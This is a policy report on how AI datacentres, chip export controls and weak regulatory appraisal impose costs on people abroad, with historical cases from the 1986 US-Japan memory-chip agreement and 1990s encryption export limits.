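Consider a large new AI datacentre that draws 1,000 MW around the clock. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each tonne of carbon dioxide does about 190 dollars of damage worldwide, through effects such as heat deaths, lost harvests and rising seas. The current administration has abandoned that figure. Using it, the datacentre's yearly damage is

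$$1{,}000\ \text{MW} \times 8{,}760\ \text{h} \times 0.313\ \text{t/MWh} \times 190\ \text{dollars/t} \approx 520\ \text{million dollars}$$

About 88% of this damage falls outside the United States. *Country-level Social Cost of Carbon* (2018), by Katharine Ricke and colleagues, gives central estimates of 48 dollars per tonne for the United States and 417 for the world. At those rates, the datacentre would cause 460 million dollars of damage a year abroad and 60 million in the United States. India's share alone, at 86 dollars per tonne, would be over 100 million.

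Spread over the 7.9 billion people outside the United States, 460 million dollars is about 6 cents per person. For all 403 sites, the figure would be about 55 cents per person. The total would be more than 4 billion dollars a year, but each person's share is too small to be worth suing over.

The dollar figures are model results and could be far off. Using Ricke and colleagues' own global figure would more than double the estimated damage. The 0.313 tonnes is an average for the power plants already on each grid, so it doesn't show how much a new datacentre would add to emissions. If a new gas plant supplies the datacentre, the figure is closer to 0.4 tonnes, excluding methane leaks. If the datacentre keeps a coal plant open, the figure could be above 0.9, and if it pays for a wind farm that would not otherwise be built, the figure could be near zero.

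In the European Union, power plants and factories need permits for their emissions, and the EU caps the number of permits. Extra electricity demand from a German datacentre may therefore raise the price of permits rather than total emissions. Other firms that need permits, such as a Polish steelmaker, would then pay more, but the datacentre would not add to the harm that climate change does to people elsewhere, such as farmers in Bangladesh.

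The IEA projects that emissions from datacentres worldwide will rise by 70% by 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. If they start from Öko-Institut's estimate of 170 million tonnes for 2025, they would reach about 290 million. The UN University study projects 399 million tonnes from slightly less electricity, so it must assume dirtier power. The IEA's April projection for 2035, 350 million tonnes, would still be only about 2% of emissions from electricity.

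### How Singapore's pause helped Johor grow

In 2019 Singapore stopped releasing state land for new datacentres. It already had more than 70, which used about 7% of its electricity, and it generated nearly all its power from imported gas. The government lifted the pause in January 2022 but rationed new capacity. In July 2023 it awarded four applicants a total of about 80 MW, less than a single large AI datacentre can use.

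The Malaysian state of Johor is across a strait about a kilometre wide from Singapore, close enough to serve Singaporean customers with almost no delay, and its land and power are cheaper. In 2021 Johor had about 10 MW of datacentres. By 2025 it had several hundred MW in operation and several thousand MW planned.

Johor officials said in 2025 that they had approved 42 projects worth more than 160 billion ringgit (about 39 billion dollars) and expected them to create about 6,000 jobs. That is more than 6 million dollars of investment per job. Construction and local suppliers employ more people, at least for a few years.

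By late 2025 Malaysia's main utility, Tenaga Nasional, had signed contracts to supply datacentres with about 6 GW, compared with peak demand of around 20 GW across Peninsular Malaysia. The datacentres were using less than 1 GW at the time because they fill up slowly, and some may never open. Planners still expected the country to need 6 to 8 GW of new gas plants by 2030. Those plants would add to the queue for turbines and, once running, to demand for LNG.

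In July 2025 Malaysia changed its electricity tariffs, raising them for datacentres by 10 to 14%, according to industry estimates. Most households' bills did not rise. The government was therefore able to put much of the visible cost on datacentres, but bills could still rise later if the country builds power plants for datacentres that never open.

Water may be harder to manage. Malaysia's water regulator said datacentres in Johor and two other states had applied for 808 million litres a day, of which it could supply about 142 million. In August 2025 Johor began charging datacentres a special water rate of more than 5 ringgit (about 1.30 dollars) per cubic metre. It had already turned down nearly 30% of datacentre applications, and in November 2025 it said it would no longer approve the types that use the most water. Some of those projects may now go to other states, to Thailand or to the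 Indonesian island of Batam, as earlier ones left Singapore.

The move also increased carbon emissions. Generating electricity in Peninsular Malaysia, where much of it comes from coal, emits about 0.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, compared with about 0.4 in Singapore. Moving a 100 MW datacentre from Singapore to Johor therefore adds about 300,000 tonnes a year. At 190 dollars of damage per tonne, this comes to about 58 million dollars a year, almost all of it outside both countries.

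The investment, tariffs and water applications are documented, but any estimate of how much of Johor's growth Singapore caused is an inference. The pause fits the timing of the first projects but can't explain the scale of the growth, because Singapore's whole datacentre industry had only about 1.4 GW of capacity and the island could never have housed everything companies now plan in Johor. Cheap land, the AI boom and US chip controls on China all contributed. Malaysia also invited the datacentres, so it is hard to call the investment a harm that Singapore imposed, though people in Johor whose water supply becomes less reliable may disagree.

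### Can datacentres make up for these costs?

Datacentres account for a small share of the expected growth in world electricity use. The IEA expects total use to grow by about 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027. If datacentres' use rises steadily towards the agency's April projection of 950 TWh in 2030, they will account for about 150 TWh of that growth, or 7%. Industry, cooling, appliances and electric vehicles account for much of the rest. This is a good reason to doubt that datacentres drive electricity prices worldwide, but the global share is a poor guide to their effect in Ireland, where they use more than a fifth of the supply.

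Datacentre owners are also the world's largest buyers of solar and wind power, according to ICEF (2025), an international clean-energy forum. Google's electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025 while its operational emissions fell by 2%, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. When calculating such emissions, a company can usually subtract the clean electricity it buys, even if its servers run on gas at night. The purchase helps people in other countries only if it leads to a wind or solar farm that would not otherwise have been built. Google's supply-chain emissions rose by 25%, partly from making servers and chips, much of which happens in Asia.

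AI might also save energy elsewhere, for example by running factories more efficiently. The IEA estimates that proven uses could save more than 13 exajoules (over 3,600 TWh) a year by 2035 if companies adopt them widely. That is about 3% of global final energy consumption and several times what datacentres will consume. But the IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4%. A government that subsidises a datacentre can claim credit only for savings that would not have happened without that datacentre.

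Better rules could lower the cost of connecting datacentres to the grid. Researchers at Duke University estimated that the US grid could take nearly 100 GW of large new loads without costly upgrades if those loads occasionally cut their use at peak times (Nicholas Institute, 2025). That would reduce the need for new power lines and turbines, but power plants would still burn fuel to supply the datacentres for the rest of the year.

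Governments can also make datacentres pay for the grid upgrades they cause. Edwards reports that on 19 November 2026 the US Senate passed a permitting bill that supporters say would make datacentres cover more of these costs. The House has not yet voted on it. Ireland's energy regulator had already gone further in December 2025, requiring large new datacentres to provide enough generation or storage to match their own demand.

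Such rules protect a country's own electricity customers, and Ireland's also protect those in Northern Ireland. They don't protect a Bangladeshi utility that buys LNG. A datacentre that has to supply its own power may also buy gas turbines that a Vietnamese utility was waiting for.

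## Must a government look at effects abroad before it acts?

Governments mostly don't have to look at effects abroad before they act. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all expect officials to study a new rule's likely effects before adopting it, but mainly the effects on their own people. These studies are not guaranteed to cover, for example, a Bangladeshi utility that pays more for gas, and US law exempts chip controls from much of the process.

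A study of this kind is called a regulatory impact assessment. Officials describe a problem, list the options (including doing nothing), estimate the costs and benefits of each, and usually publish the results so that people can object. The result can depend on whose costs they count. Suppose a rule brings a country's own citizens 50 million dollars in benefits, costs them 30 million and costs foreigners 40 million. Officials will report a gain of 20 million dollars if they count only citizens, but a loss of 20 million if they count everybody.

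### How US chip rules avoid the usual process

US agencies normally must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before the rule takes effect. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from this duty. It also stops courts from reviewing them under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal rule. The Export Control Reform Act makes it US policy to consider how export controls would affect the American economy before using them, but has no such policy for other economies.

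The exemption also lets an agency skip a second study. The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 generally requires agencies to analyse how a rule would affect small businesses and other small organisations, but not when they can skip publishing a proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) skipped the analysis for *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule of 16 January 2025 for chip factories. A year later, when BIS loosened its policy on chips for China, it again wrote that it had prepared no flexibility analysis because the law did not require one.

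Even a full analysis would have left out almost everyone this report is about. To count as a small business, a company must have a place of business in the United States and either operate mainly there or contribute significantly to the US economy, for example by paying taxes. A cloud company in Nairobi with no American office does not qualify. Courts have also held that an agency need only consider the businesses it regulates directly, so a small American company that only pays more for chips may be left out too.

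Chip rules are not free of every duty. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, tells agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of their rules. It exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, but not rules on exporting civilian goods, so it covers most AI chips. An agency must send the White House budget office an assessment of any rule that counts as "significant", and must put numbers on the effects of the most expensive ones where it can. But nobody can enforce the order in court, and BIS published very little about the effects of three recent chip rules:

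| Rule | "Significant"? | Effects that BIS estimated under its rule-making duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, 15 January 2025 | Yes | 800 more submissions |
| Chip factory rule, 16 January 2025 | No | 375 more licence applications a year; 1,704 other submissions |
| Looser policy on chips for China, 15 January 2026 | Yes | 100 more licence applications a year |

These are paperwork estimates, which a separate law requires. BIS may have given the budget office a fuller assessment that it did not publish. The published estimates look hasty. BIS calculated that the 100 extra applications would take 28.3 hours, but at its own figure of 29.7 minutes each, they would take about 50 hours.

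Paperwork can be a tiny part of what a licence costs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that each submission under the Diffusion Rule would take between half an hour and an hour and a half, so 800 of them would take at most 1,200 hours. If each submission delayed 1,000 chips by a month, and the buyers would have rented them out for 2 dollars an hour, 70% of the time, the buyers would lose about 800 million dollars in revenue. The 1,000 chips and the month are assumptions, and somebody else might use the chips in the meantime, so the world might lose less than the buyers. Once BIS had forecast the number of submissions, it needed only two more figures, the number of chips per submission and the length of the delay, to make a first estimate of the cost of waiting.

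The chip factory rule, which BIS did not classify as significant, shows how a burden on foreign companies can go unexamined. It required factories to presume that many advanced chips needed a licence, but gave them an easier path for designs from 33 approved companies, all American, European, Japanese or Taiwanese. A start-up in Bengaluru could ask for approval too, or use another route, which might involve extra vetting and reports to the US government. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed the other routes for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

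BIS issued the November rule, like the earlier ones, without first proposing it, so it did not have to prepare a flexibility analysis. Foreigners can still send comments, but these may not reach the people who made the choices. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

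Comments on a rule already in force can still influence later rules. BIS wrote the chip factory rule partly because companies that commented on its October 2022 controls had asked for clearer instructions, though they waited 27 months for them. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies had asked for comments on 77 major rules in its sample that they had issued without a proposal, but never responded to the comments on 26 of them.

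### Whose costs count in US guidance?

If BIS did publish a full analysis of a chip rule, it would follow Circular A-4, the budget office's instructions on weighing costs and benefits. The 2003 version directs agencies to focus on US citizens and residents. Agencies may also evaluate effects abroad but must report them separately.

Under the 2003 version, agencies also count some harm to foreigners as a benefit. They normally leave transfers out of the total, but they count money that moves from foreigners to Americans as a benefit to the United States. The hypothetical export restriction from the start of this account brought the exporting country 40 million dollars through higher prices, cost it 15 million in lost sales and cost foreigners 50 million. The agency's main result would be a gain of 25 million dollars. The foreigners' loss would appear in a separate section, if the agency chose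 to estimate it.

The Biden administration's 2023 revision kept the focus on Americans in many cases but let agencies include people abroad in the main analysis in some circumstances. For example, agencies could include them when harm to foreigners was a useful proxy for harm to American interests such as diplomacy, or when counting that harm might persuade other countries to cut their own pollution. These reasons mostly concern American self-interest, so the revision did not treat foreigners' losses as important in themselves.

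The Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* describes the revision as one of several positive changes to how agencies develop rules. The Center for Regulatory Freedom, a campaign group linked to the conservative conference CPAC, objected that agencies could weigh benefits to the whole world against costs to Americans alone. That is a fair objection to any analysis that counts benefits for one group of people and costs for another. But an agency could also fix the mismatch by counting costs to foreigners, which would make export controls look worse.

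On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 one. The change probably made little difference for chip rules. The Biden administration's own revision was in force when it issued the Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports to most countries, but BIS published no estimate of what the caps would cost those countries.

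Climate policy shows how much the choice to count harm abroad can matter. The first Trump administration counted only the damage that carbon dioxide does inside the United States, while earlier officials had counted damage worldwide. In *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), the GAO found that the domestic figure was about seven times lower. A rule that cost 20 dollars for each tonne of emissions it prevented would have passed a cost-benefit test at the old figure of about 50 dollars and failed at the new one of about 7.

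### Environmental harm abroad

Executive Order 12114, which President Carter issued in 1979, comes closer to what bystanders would want. It requires federal agencies to study major actions that would significantly harm the environment of a foreign country that is not taking part or otherwise involved in the action. Such a country is almost exactly a third country in the sense used here.

But the order exempts export licences, as well as actions that the President or a cabinet member directs where national security is involved. It defines the environment as natural and physical surroundings, leaving out economic and social effects, so it does not cover a more expensive phone or a delayed chip. It also gives nobody a right to sue.

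The order was still in force in 2025, when the Trump administration withdrew the White House's regulations on domestic environmental studies. Congress had meanwhile made clear that the main environmental law, the National Environmental Policy Act, does not cover decisions whose effects are entirely abroad. Datacentre emissions do damage both at home and abroad, so a federal permit for a large datacentre could fall under that law. Even then, a study of the site would include little about Bangladesh unless officials chose to estimate climate damage there.

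### The European Union's duty to developing countries

The EU has a stronger duty on paper. Its founding treaties require it to take account of development aims in any policy likely to affect developing countries. In its Better Regulation toolbox, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, instructs staff to check whether a proposal could affect developing countries, particularly the poorest, and if so which countries and groups of people would gain or lose. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the draft assessment and can send it back.

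The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, shows how narrowly effects abroad can be assessed. It discussed countries outside the EU mainly as the homes of competing suppliers, who would have to meet the same requirements as European ones. It did not estimate what the law would cost developing countries.

The Commission had some of the figures needed to do so. It expected an average "high-risk" AI system, such as software for screening job applicants, to cost about 170,000 euros. Meeting the requirements would add 6,000 to 7,000 euros and having the system checked another 3,000 to 7,500, for a total of 5 to 9% of the price. If a Kenyan company sold a system for 30,000 euros and faced the same costs, those costs would equal 30 to 48% of the price. In a study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a new quality management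 system would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros for a company that had none. The Commission did not have a count of the companies in Kenya and similar countries that sell such systems to Europe. There may have been very few in 2021, in which case the omission mattered little at the time.

The omission does not seem to have been unusual. An external evaluation for the Commission, published in 2018 and covering 2009 to 2016, found that many impact assessments paid little attention to developing countries even where effects on them were likely. Going to court is unlikely to help. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Czech challenge to a firearms law that had no impact assessment, because lawmakers had enough information from other sources.

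The toolbox also applies only to the Commission's own work. National governments decide many security measures themselves, including the most important European export control in the AI supply chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that the Dutch government added advanced lithography equipment to its control list for all regions in September 2024. The Commission had no part in that decision, so its staff had no reason to ask how the control would affect a chipmaker in India.

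### The carbon border levy

A government can also foresee a harm and go ahead anyway. Since January 2026, the EU has charged a carbon border levy on imports such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser, based on the carbon dioxide that their production emits. The levy stops foreign producers from undercutting European ones that must pay for their emissions.

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission recognised that the levy could hurt some of the world's poorest countries. As a group, they sold the EU little of what the levy covers, but a few depended heavily on one product. Mozambique, which exported most of its aluminium to Europe, was the clearest case. The Commission proposed technical help with cutting emissions instead of an exemption. On the day it published the proposal, UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, released model estimates that the levy, with a carbon price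 of 44 dollars a tonne, would lower developing countries' income by 5.9 billion dollars and raise developed countries' income by 2.5 billion.

Lawmakers therefore knew about the problem. In 2022 the European Parliament voted for the EU to give the least developed countries at least as much money as the levy raised, to help their industries cut emissions. The final law of 2023 commits the EU in general terms to supporting poorer countries and requires the Commission to report on how the levy affects them. It does not guarantee that amount or include an exemption.

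The assessment may have made it easier for the Parliament to argue for compensation, but it could not make governments agree to pay. There was also a reasonable argument against an exemption, because companies might have moved polluting factories to the exempt countries.

The harm will also arrive slowly. If making a tonne of aluminium directly emits 1.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the carbon price is 80 euros a tonne, the full charge is 128 euros, or about 5% of a metal price of 2,500 euros. But in 2026 importers pay for only about 2.5% of the emissions, or roughly 3 euros. They will not pay the full charge until 2034.

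By then Mozambique may have little aluminium to tax. In 2025 South32, the Australian company that runs the country's only smelter, announced that it would stop production in March 2026 because it could not get affordable electricity. The Commission was right that Mozambique was exposed, but it would be wrong to attribute the lost exports to the levy, because the smelter would have stopped production without it.

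### Whose welfare does the United Kingdom count?

British officials follow the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising policies and spending, which measures a policy's value to UK society. The 2003 edition told them to quantify effects on non-residents separately if these might change the conclusion. It added that a proposal should not generally go ahead if it left the UK worse off, even if the world as a whole gained. The Treasury has since rewritten the guide several times, but it still measures value by the welfare of people in the UK. Foreign aid is an exception because its purpose is to benefit people elsewhere.

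Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland share a wholesale electricity market, so a UK appraisal that counts only domestic effects can leave out costs across the border. Suppose the UK government subsidises a datacentre in Belfast, and the extra demand raises the wholesale price across the island by 1 euro per MWh. British officials would count the 7.5 million euros a year this costs customers in Northern Ireland, but not the 32 million euros it costs customers in the Republic, who use about 32 TWh a year. The appraisal would therefore miss four-fifths of the cost to electricity customers.

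British appraisals account better for carbon emissions. Since 2009, officials have valued emissions at what it costs to meet climate targets, rather than at an estimate of the damage they do. The central value for 2030, set in 2021, is £280 a tonne in 2020 prices. If the Belfast datacentre added 100,000 tonnes in 2030, the appraisal would include a cost of £28 million. A Bangladeshi farmer benefits from this method even though the Green Book doesn't count the farmer's welfare. But climate targets exist because governments negotiated over emissions for decades, and there are no comparable targets for memory chip prices or turbine waiting times.

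### Are there good reasons to leave foreigners out?

The main defence of not looking at effects abroad is that governments answer to their own voters. Someone who shares Thomas Nagel's view of economic fairness can reasonably give a Malaysian company's lost profits no weight in an American decision.

That argument is about how much weight to give foreigners' losses, not whether to estimate them. Even a purely selfish government has reasons to know how large they are, because other countries may retaliate or buy from someone else. Publishing the figure carries some risk. If BIS estimated that a rule would cost Malaysia 3 billion dollars, Malaysian negotiators would quote the estimate back to it. Analysts' time is also limited, and studying Malaysia leaves less of it for American companies. These are reasons to keep the study short or confidential.

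The need for secrecy is a stronger reason not to consult on some rules. If a government announces that it may restrict a chip in six months, the companies it is worried about will buy as many as they can. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips because they feared new US controls. The US announced the controls two months later. A consultation would have given buyers more certainty about what to stockpile.

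But this reasoning does not apply to the January 2026 rule, which loosened the policy on exports to China, because buyers have no reason to stockpile chips that are about to become easier to buy. BIS could have asked Indian and Brazilian customers, without revealing anything sensitive, whether sales to China would delay their orders. Where surprise does matter, officials can make an estimate in private and publish it once the rule is in force, since the effect of a licence requirement on Indonesian universities, for example, does not need to stay secret.

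Governments also argue that they have to act quickly. Chips improve every year, smugglers adapt, and a full impact assessment can take the European Commission more than a year. Urgency is a good reason to skip a long study when officials have just discovered a way round the controls. It is a weaker reason in the case of the chip factory rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had concluded "over the past year" that its controls needed changing.

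Some chip rules can clearly wait. The FAR Council published *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a proposal to restrict which semiconductors the US government may buy, before making a final rule. Congress had passed the underlying ban in December 2022 and given agencies five years to prepare. Five years is far too long for a control aimed at smugglers, but the proposal shows that officials can address a security risk from chips in public when they have time.

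In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several proposals it considered urgent. The Commission had put forward one of them without a full impact assessment, although it would reduce companies' duties to check for abuses by their suppliers, many of which are outside the EU.

A rule issued quickly can still take a long time to settle. The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule without first publishing a proposal, but gave most companies four months to comply, which was long enough for a basic study of the countries whose chip imports it capped. Those countries and the chip companies objected after publication instead of before, and in May 2025 the next administration abandoned the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Morrison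 Foerster writes that for the 18 months in between, it was unclear which parts were still valid.

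## What did earlier controls on chips and encryption do to bystanders?

In September 1986, the United States and Japan signed an agreement to keep memory-chip prices up, and chip buyers in third countries had no say in it. Foreign internet users also had no say in the 1990s, when the United States limited the strength of the encryption that American companies could export. Both policies are old enough that we can examine how they affected outsiders and whether anyone predicted those effects.

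### The 1986 agreement on memory chips

In 1985 demand for computers slumped and the price of memory chips (DRAM) collapsed. Almost every American company that sold DRAM to others stopped making it. The US industry accused Japanese rivals of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the home price. To avoid US anti-dumping duties, Japanese companies accepted minimum prices in the United States, and Japan's government promised to watch for low prices elsewhere.

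Every quarter, the US Commerce Department set a separate minimum price for each company. According to the economist Kenneth Flamm's *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (1993), this floor was roughly the company's projected cost for the previous quarter, which officials estimated from its actual cost in the quarter before that. The floor therefore relied on cost data from two quarters earlier, while costs fell as companies gained experience, by 28% with each doubling of total output according to an industry rule of thumb that Flamm cites. A company that doubled its total output in those six months could cut its cost from $2.50 to $1.80 and still face a floor well above $1.80. Within weeks of the first floors, the US price of the 256K DRAM, the main memory chip of the day, had almost doubled, according to Douglas Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996).

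If the price floors had applied only in the United States, American computer makers would have paid more for chips than their foreign rivals, and Japanese companies could have kept selling cheaply in Europe and Asia, where American chipmakers also wanted customers. The American industry therefore insisted that the agreement cover third countries, intending to raise prices for bystanders there too.

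Japan's trade ministry, MITI, monitored chip exports to 16 markets, which together with the United States took nearly all of Japan's chip exports. The details are in *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), a dispute panel report under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. MITI used a licensing system that Japan had built to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. In January 1987 it cut the value above which a shipment needed a licence from 1 million yen to 50,000 yen (about 330 dollars), and applications almost doubled. It also pressed companies to reduce output to 23% below the late-1986 level in the first quarter of 1987, and to 32% below that level in the second.

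These requests were officially voluntary, and many companies ignored them at first. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods. According to Irwin, $135 million of this was for continued dumping in third countries.

### What buyers abroad paid

Governments outside the agreement told the GATT panel that their electronics companies were paying more for memory chips and waiting longer for them:

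| | Reported price rise | Reported supply problems |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 50%, from 1.80 to 2.70 dollars | Waits of up to three months instead of four to six weeks |
| Australia | 49%, from 4.16 to 6.20 Australian dollars | Delays of six to eight weeks; small orders impossible to fill |
| Hong Kong | 20 to 50% | Late deliveries, and exporters who could not get licences |
| Brazil | 10 to 25% | Few suppliers outside Japan and the United States |

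These figures are claims, mostly passed on from companies with a reason to complain. Singapore said that small assembly firms suffered most because they had no long-term contracts and could not afford to hold large stocks.

The size of the price rise in Europe depends on the starting date. According to contract prices that the United States gave the panel, a 256K DRAM cost $2.50 just before the agreement, $1.90 in February 1987 and $2.75 that October. The price therefore rose 45% in eight months, but only 10% from its level before the agreement. A computer with one megabyte of memory needed 32 of these chips, so the larger rise added about $27 to its cost and the smaller one $8.

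The European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, instead used a forecast as its counterfactual. The market research firm Dataquest had forecast lower prices for 1987, and the EC blamed MITI for the gap between forecast and actual prices. Japan replied that a forecast based on past data could not allow for changes such as the market's recovery. The United States objected that the EC had misreported some prices. It also pointed out that the EC was investigating Japanese companies for selling the same chips too cheaply. The EC was representing both European chipmakers, who wanted higher prices, and European computer makers, who wanted lower ones.

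### How much of the rise did the agreement cause?

Prices rose much further in 1988. Flamm reports that US spot prices, which buyers without contracts pay, roughly quadrupled in the first months of the year, and that Europe was also short of chips. Irwin attributes the increase mainly to a surge in demand from computer makers and partly to MITI's production cuts.

Flamm considers three causes, which may all have contributed. Chipmakers may have underestimated demand and overestimated how many working chips their factories would produce. MITI's guidance may have left them with too little capacity. Or they may have colluded. American chipmakers favoured a version of the last explanation, in which Japanese companies had sold at a loss to drive out competitors and were now profiting from it.

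From late 1987 to late 1989, American buyers paid well above the price floors for 256K chips under contract, so the floors did not directly cause the 1988 price rise. If the agreement kept prices high in those years, it did so by discouraging investment in factories or by helping competitors cooperate.

Flamm found some evidence that Japanese companies cooperated. When demand weakened in 1989, they cut output and kept prices far above the floors, although MITI had publicly given up its production controls. Someone who had attended meetings of managers from rival companies told him that each company had printouts of the others' output and capacity. Flamm argues that before 1986, Japanese producers had managed to jointly limit output or exports only when politicians or officials pressed them to. That counts against the American chipmakers' story and suggests that the companies learned to cooperate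 through the agreement. But Flamm acknowledges that the evidence is anecdotal, because nobody outside the companies had data on their profit margins.

Regional price differences are better evidence that policy affected third countries. A worldwide surge in demand should raise prices everywhere, but in 1988 large buyers in Japan paid substantially less than contract customers abroad. Flamm makes this argument in *Mismanaged Trade?* (1996). Jeffrey Hart, in his review of the book, *Flawed Policy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), accepts that price differences between North America, Western Europe and Asia probably began with the cuts in Japanese investment. Richard Baldwin points out in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (1994) that the agreement's price floors did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers gained an advantage over foreign rivals.

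Most of what American buyers lost went to chipmakers. Irwin cites a rough estimate that these buyers lost $1.2 billion, while foreign chipmakers gained $835 million and American chipmakers gained $260 million. Nobody received the remaining $105 million, or about 9% of the loss. The estimate does not cover buyers in other countries.

Some bystanders gained. The agreement did not cover South Korean companies, and higher prices helped them enter the market. Their share of world production of the next generation of chips, the 1M DRAM, rose from 2% in 1987 to 15% in 1989, according to data in Flamm's paper. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since latecomers usually gain share as a chip matures. Samsung, one of these South Korean companies, is among the firms benefiting most from today's memory shortage.

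### Who had warned of higher prices?

Economists in several US agencies feared that a deal would create a worldwide cartel, with governments fixing prices and dividing up markets. This was close to what Flamm later described. But this account of their fears comes from Irwin, who worked for the White House's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986 and 1987 and published it a decade later. He reports no forecast of how far prices would rise or when.

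In March 1982, while Japan's trade ministry, MITI, was telling companies to hold back exports, the American price of an earlier memory chip suddenly doubled. Despite this precedent, the main association of American electronics companies, which included large chip buyers, supported the chipmakers' complaint about access to the Japanese market. Irwin writes that its members were shocked when the first price floors appeared.

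The EC took its complaint to GATT in October 1986, about a month after the signing and well before European prices peaked. Its claim of harm was then largely a prediction, and it turned out to be at least partly right.

### The GATT ruling and its limits

Japan mainly argued that its requests to companies were not legally binding. In March 1988 the panel found that companies had strong enough reasons to comply anyway and that the restriction depended on government action, so it ruled that Japan was illegally restricting exports. It also ruled against delays of up to three months in issuing licences, but rejected the EC's claim that Japan gave American chips better access to its market.

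The panel did not decide how much the agreement had raised prices. It wrote that the data "did not present a clear picture", though there was some evidence of a rise. The EC won without having to prove what its computer makers had lost, because GATT practice presumed that a breach of the rules harmed the country that complained.

Japan separated price monitoring from licensing in November 1987 to try to end the delays. *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reports that in March 1989 Japan told GATT it would collect export prices only after shipment. By then the five-year agreement was half over, and the worst of the shortage had passed.

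European computer makers benefited only briefly. In 1989 the EC made its own agreement with Japan on minimum chip prices, according to Irwin. American computer makers did better. Three of them founded a lobby group, the Computer Systems Policy Project, that year, and the American and Japanese governments dropped the price floors when they renewed their agreement in 1991.

### Weak encryption for export

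The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. From 1992, companies could get quick permission to export ordinary software if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer testing a billion keys a second could try them all in about 18 minutes. The same computer would need far longer than the age of the universe to try every possible 128-bit key, a length Americans could use within the US.

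The policy targeted hostile governments, terrorists and criminals, but it also applied to almost everyone else outside the United States and Canada, including Danish shoppers and Brazilian banks.

Netscape, which made the leading web browser, had to work within these limits when it designed SSL, the system that protects web pages carrying passwords and card numbers. At the start of a connection, the browser lists the kinds of encryption it can use and the website picks one. An American shop might have some customers with the strong domestic browser and others with the weak export version, so SSL included export modes for the weak version. To agree on a secret key, the two computers use numbers much longer than the key itself, and the export modes limited these numbers to 512 bits.

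Some foreigners were affected immediately. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used idle time on about 120 computers to break a 40-bit SSL message in eight days. In 1997 Swedes learned that their parliament and tax authority used an export version of the email program Lotus Notes that gave the US National Security Agency (NSA) part of every encryption key.

South Korea developed its own strong cipher, SEED, in the late 1990s. Browsers did not support it, so Korean banks had customers install an add-on that worked only in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Many Koreans still depended on that browser for banking and shopping more than a decade later. The American limits gave South Korea a reason to develop its own cipher, but the country's own security rules did much to prolong the dependence on Internet Explorer.

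### Why the weak modes outlived the rules

The United States dropped most of the limits in January 2000. By then the export modes were part of software all over the world. Many website owners did not know the modes were there, and those who switched them off might lose a few customers with old browsers for no visible benefit. OpenSSL, the free software many websites use for encryption, included the modes in its default settings until 2015.

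In 2015 researchers showed that leaving export-strength encryption enabled was unsafe, even though two modern computers would normally choose something stronger. Someone able to interfere with a connection could sometimes make both sides use export-strength keys without either noticing. Breaking a 512-bit key had taken an international team several months in 1999, but by 2015 it took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing power.

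Benjamin Beurdouche, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues described the flaw known as FREAK in *A Messy State of the Union* (2015). When they announced it that March, scans by University of Michigan researchers found that about 37% of websites with certificates that browsers trust still accepted the export mode it relied on. About a tenth of the million most popular domains did. The NSA's public website was among those affected. An attack also required a particular bug in the visitor's browser, so the 37% figure does not measure the share of connections at risk.

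David Adrian, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues reported Logjam two months later in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). The attack exploited a flaw in the design of the protocol, so it needed no such bug. It affected 8.4% of the million most popular domains, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. After a week of calculation for that number, the team could break individual connections in about a minute.

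These shares measure only exposure to attack. There is no public record of anyone losing money to either flaw, though a successful attack would leave few traces. The 512-bit modes clearly existed because of the export rules, but website owners and software makers had 15 years to remove them. They also left in place other old weaknesses that no government had asked for. For example, Adrian and colleagues warned that a government might also be able to break some widely used 1,024-bit numbers, which the export rules had not required.

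### What the critics of the encryption limits foresaw

Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to study the policy. Its report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), warned that the limits would cost American companies sales. It also warned that the limits weakened security at home, because some companies sold the weak version to everybody to avoid the expense of making two. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually. The report focused mainly on American interests, and the harms it described would last as long as the rules did.

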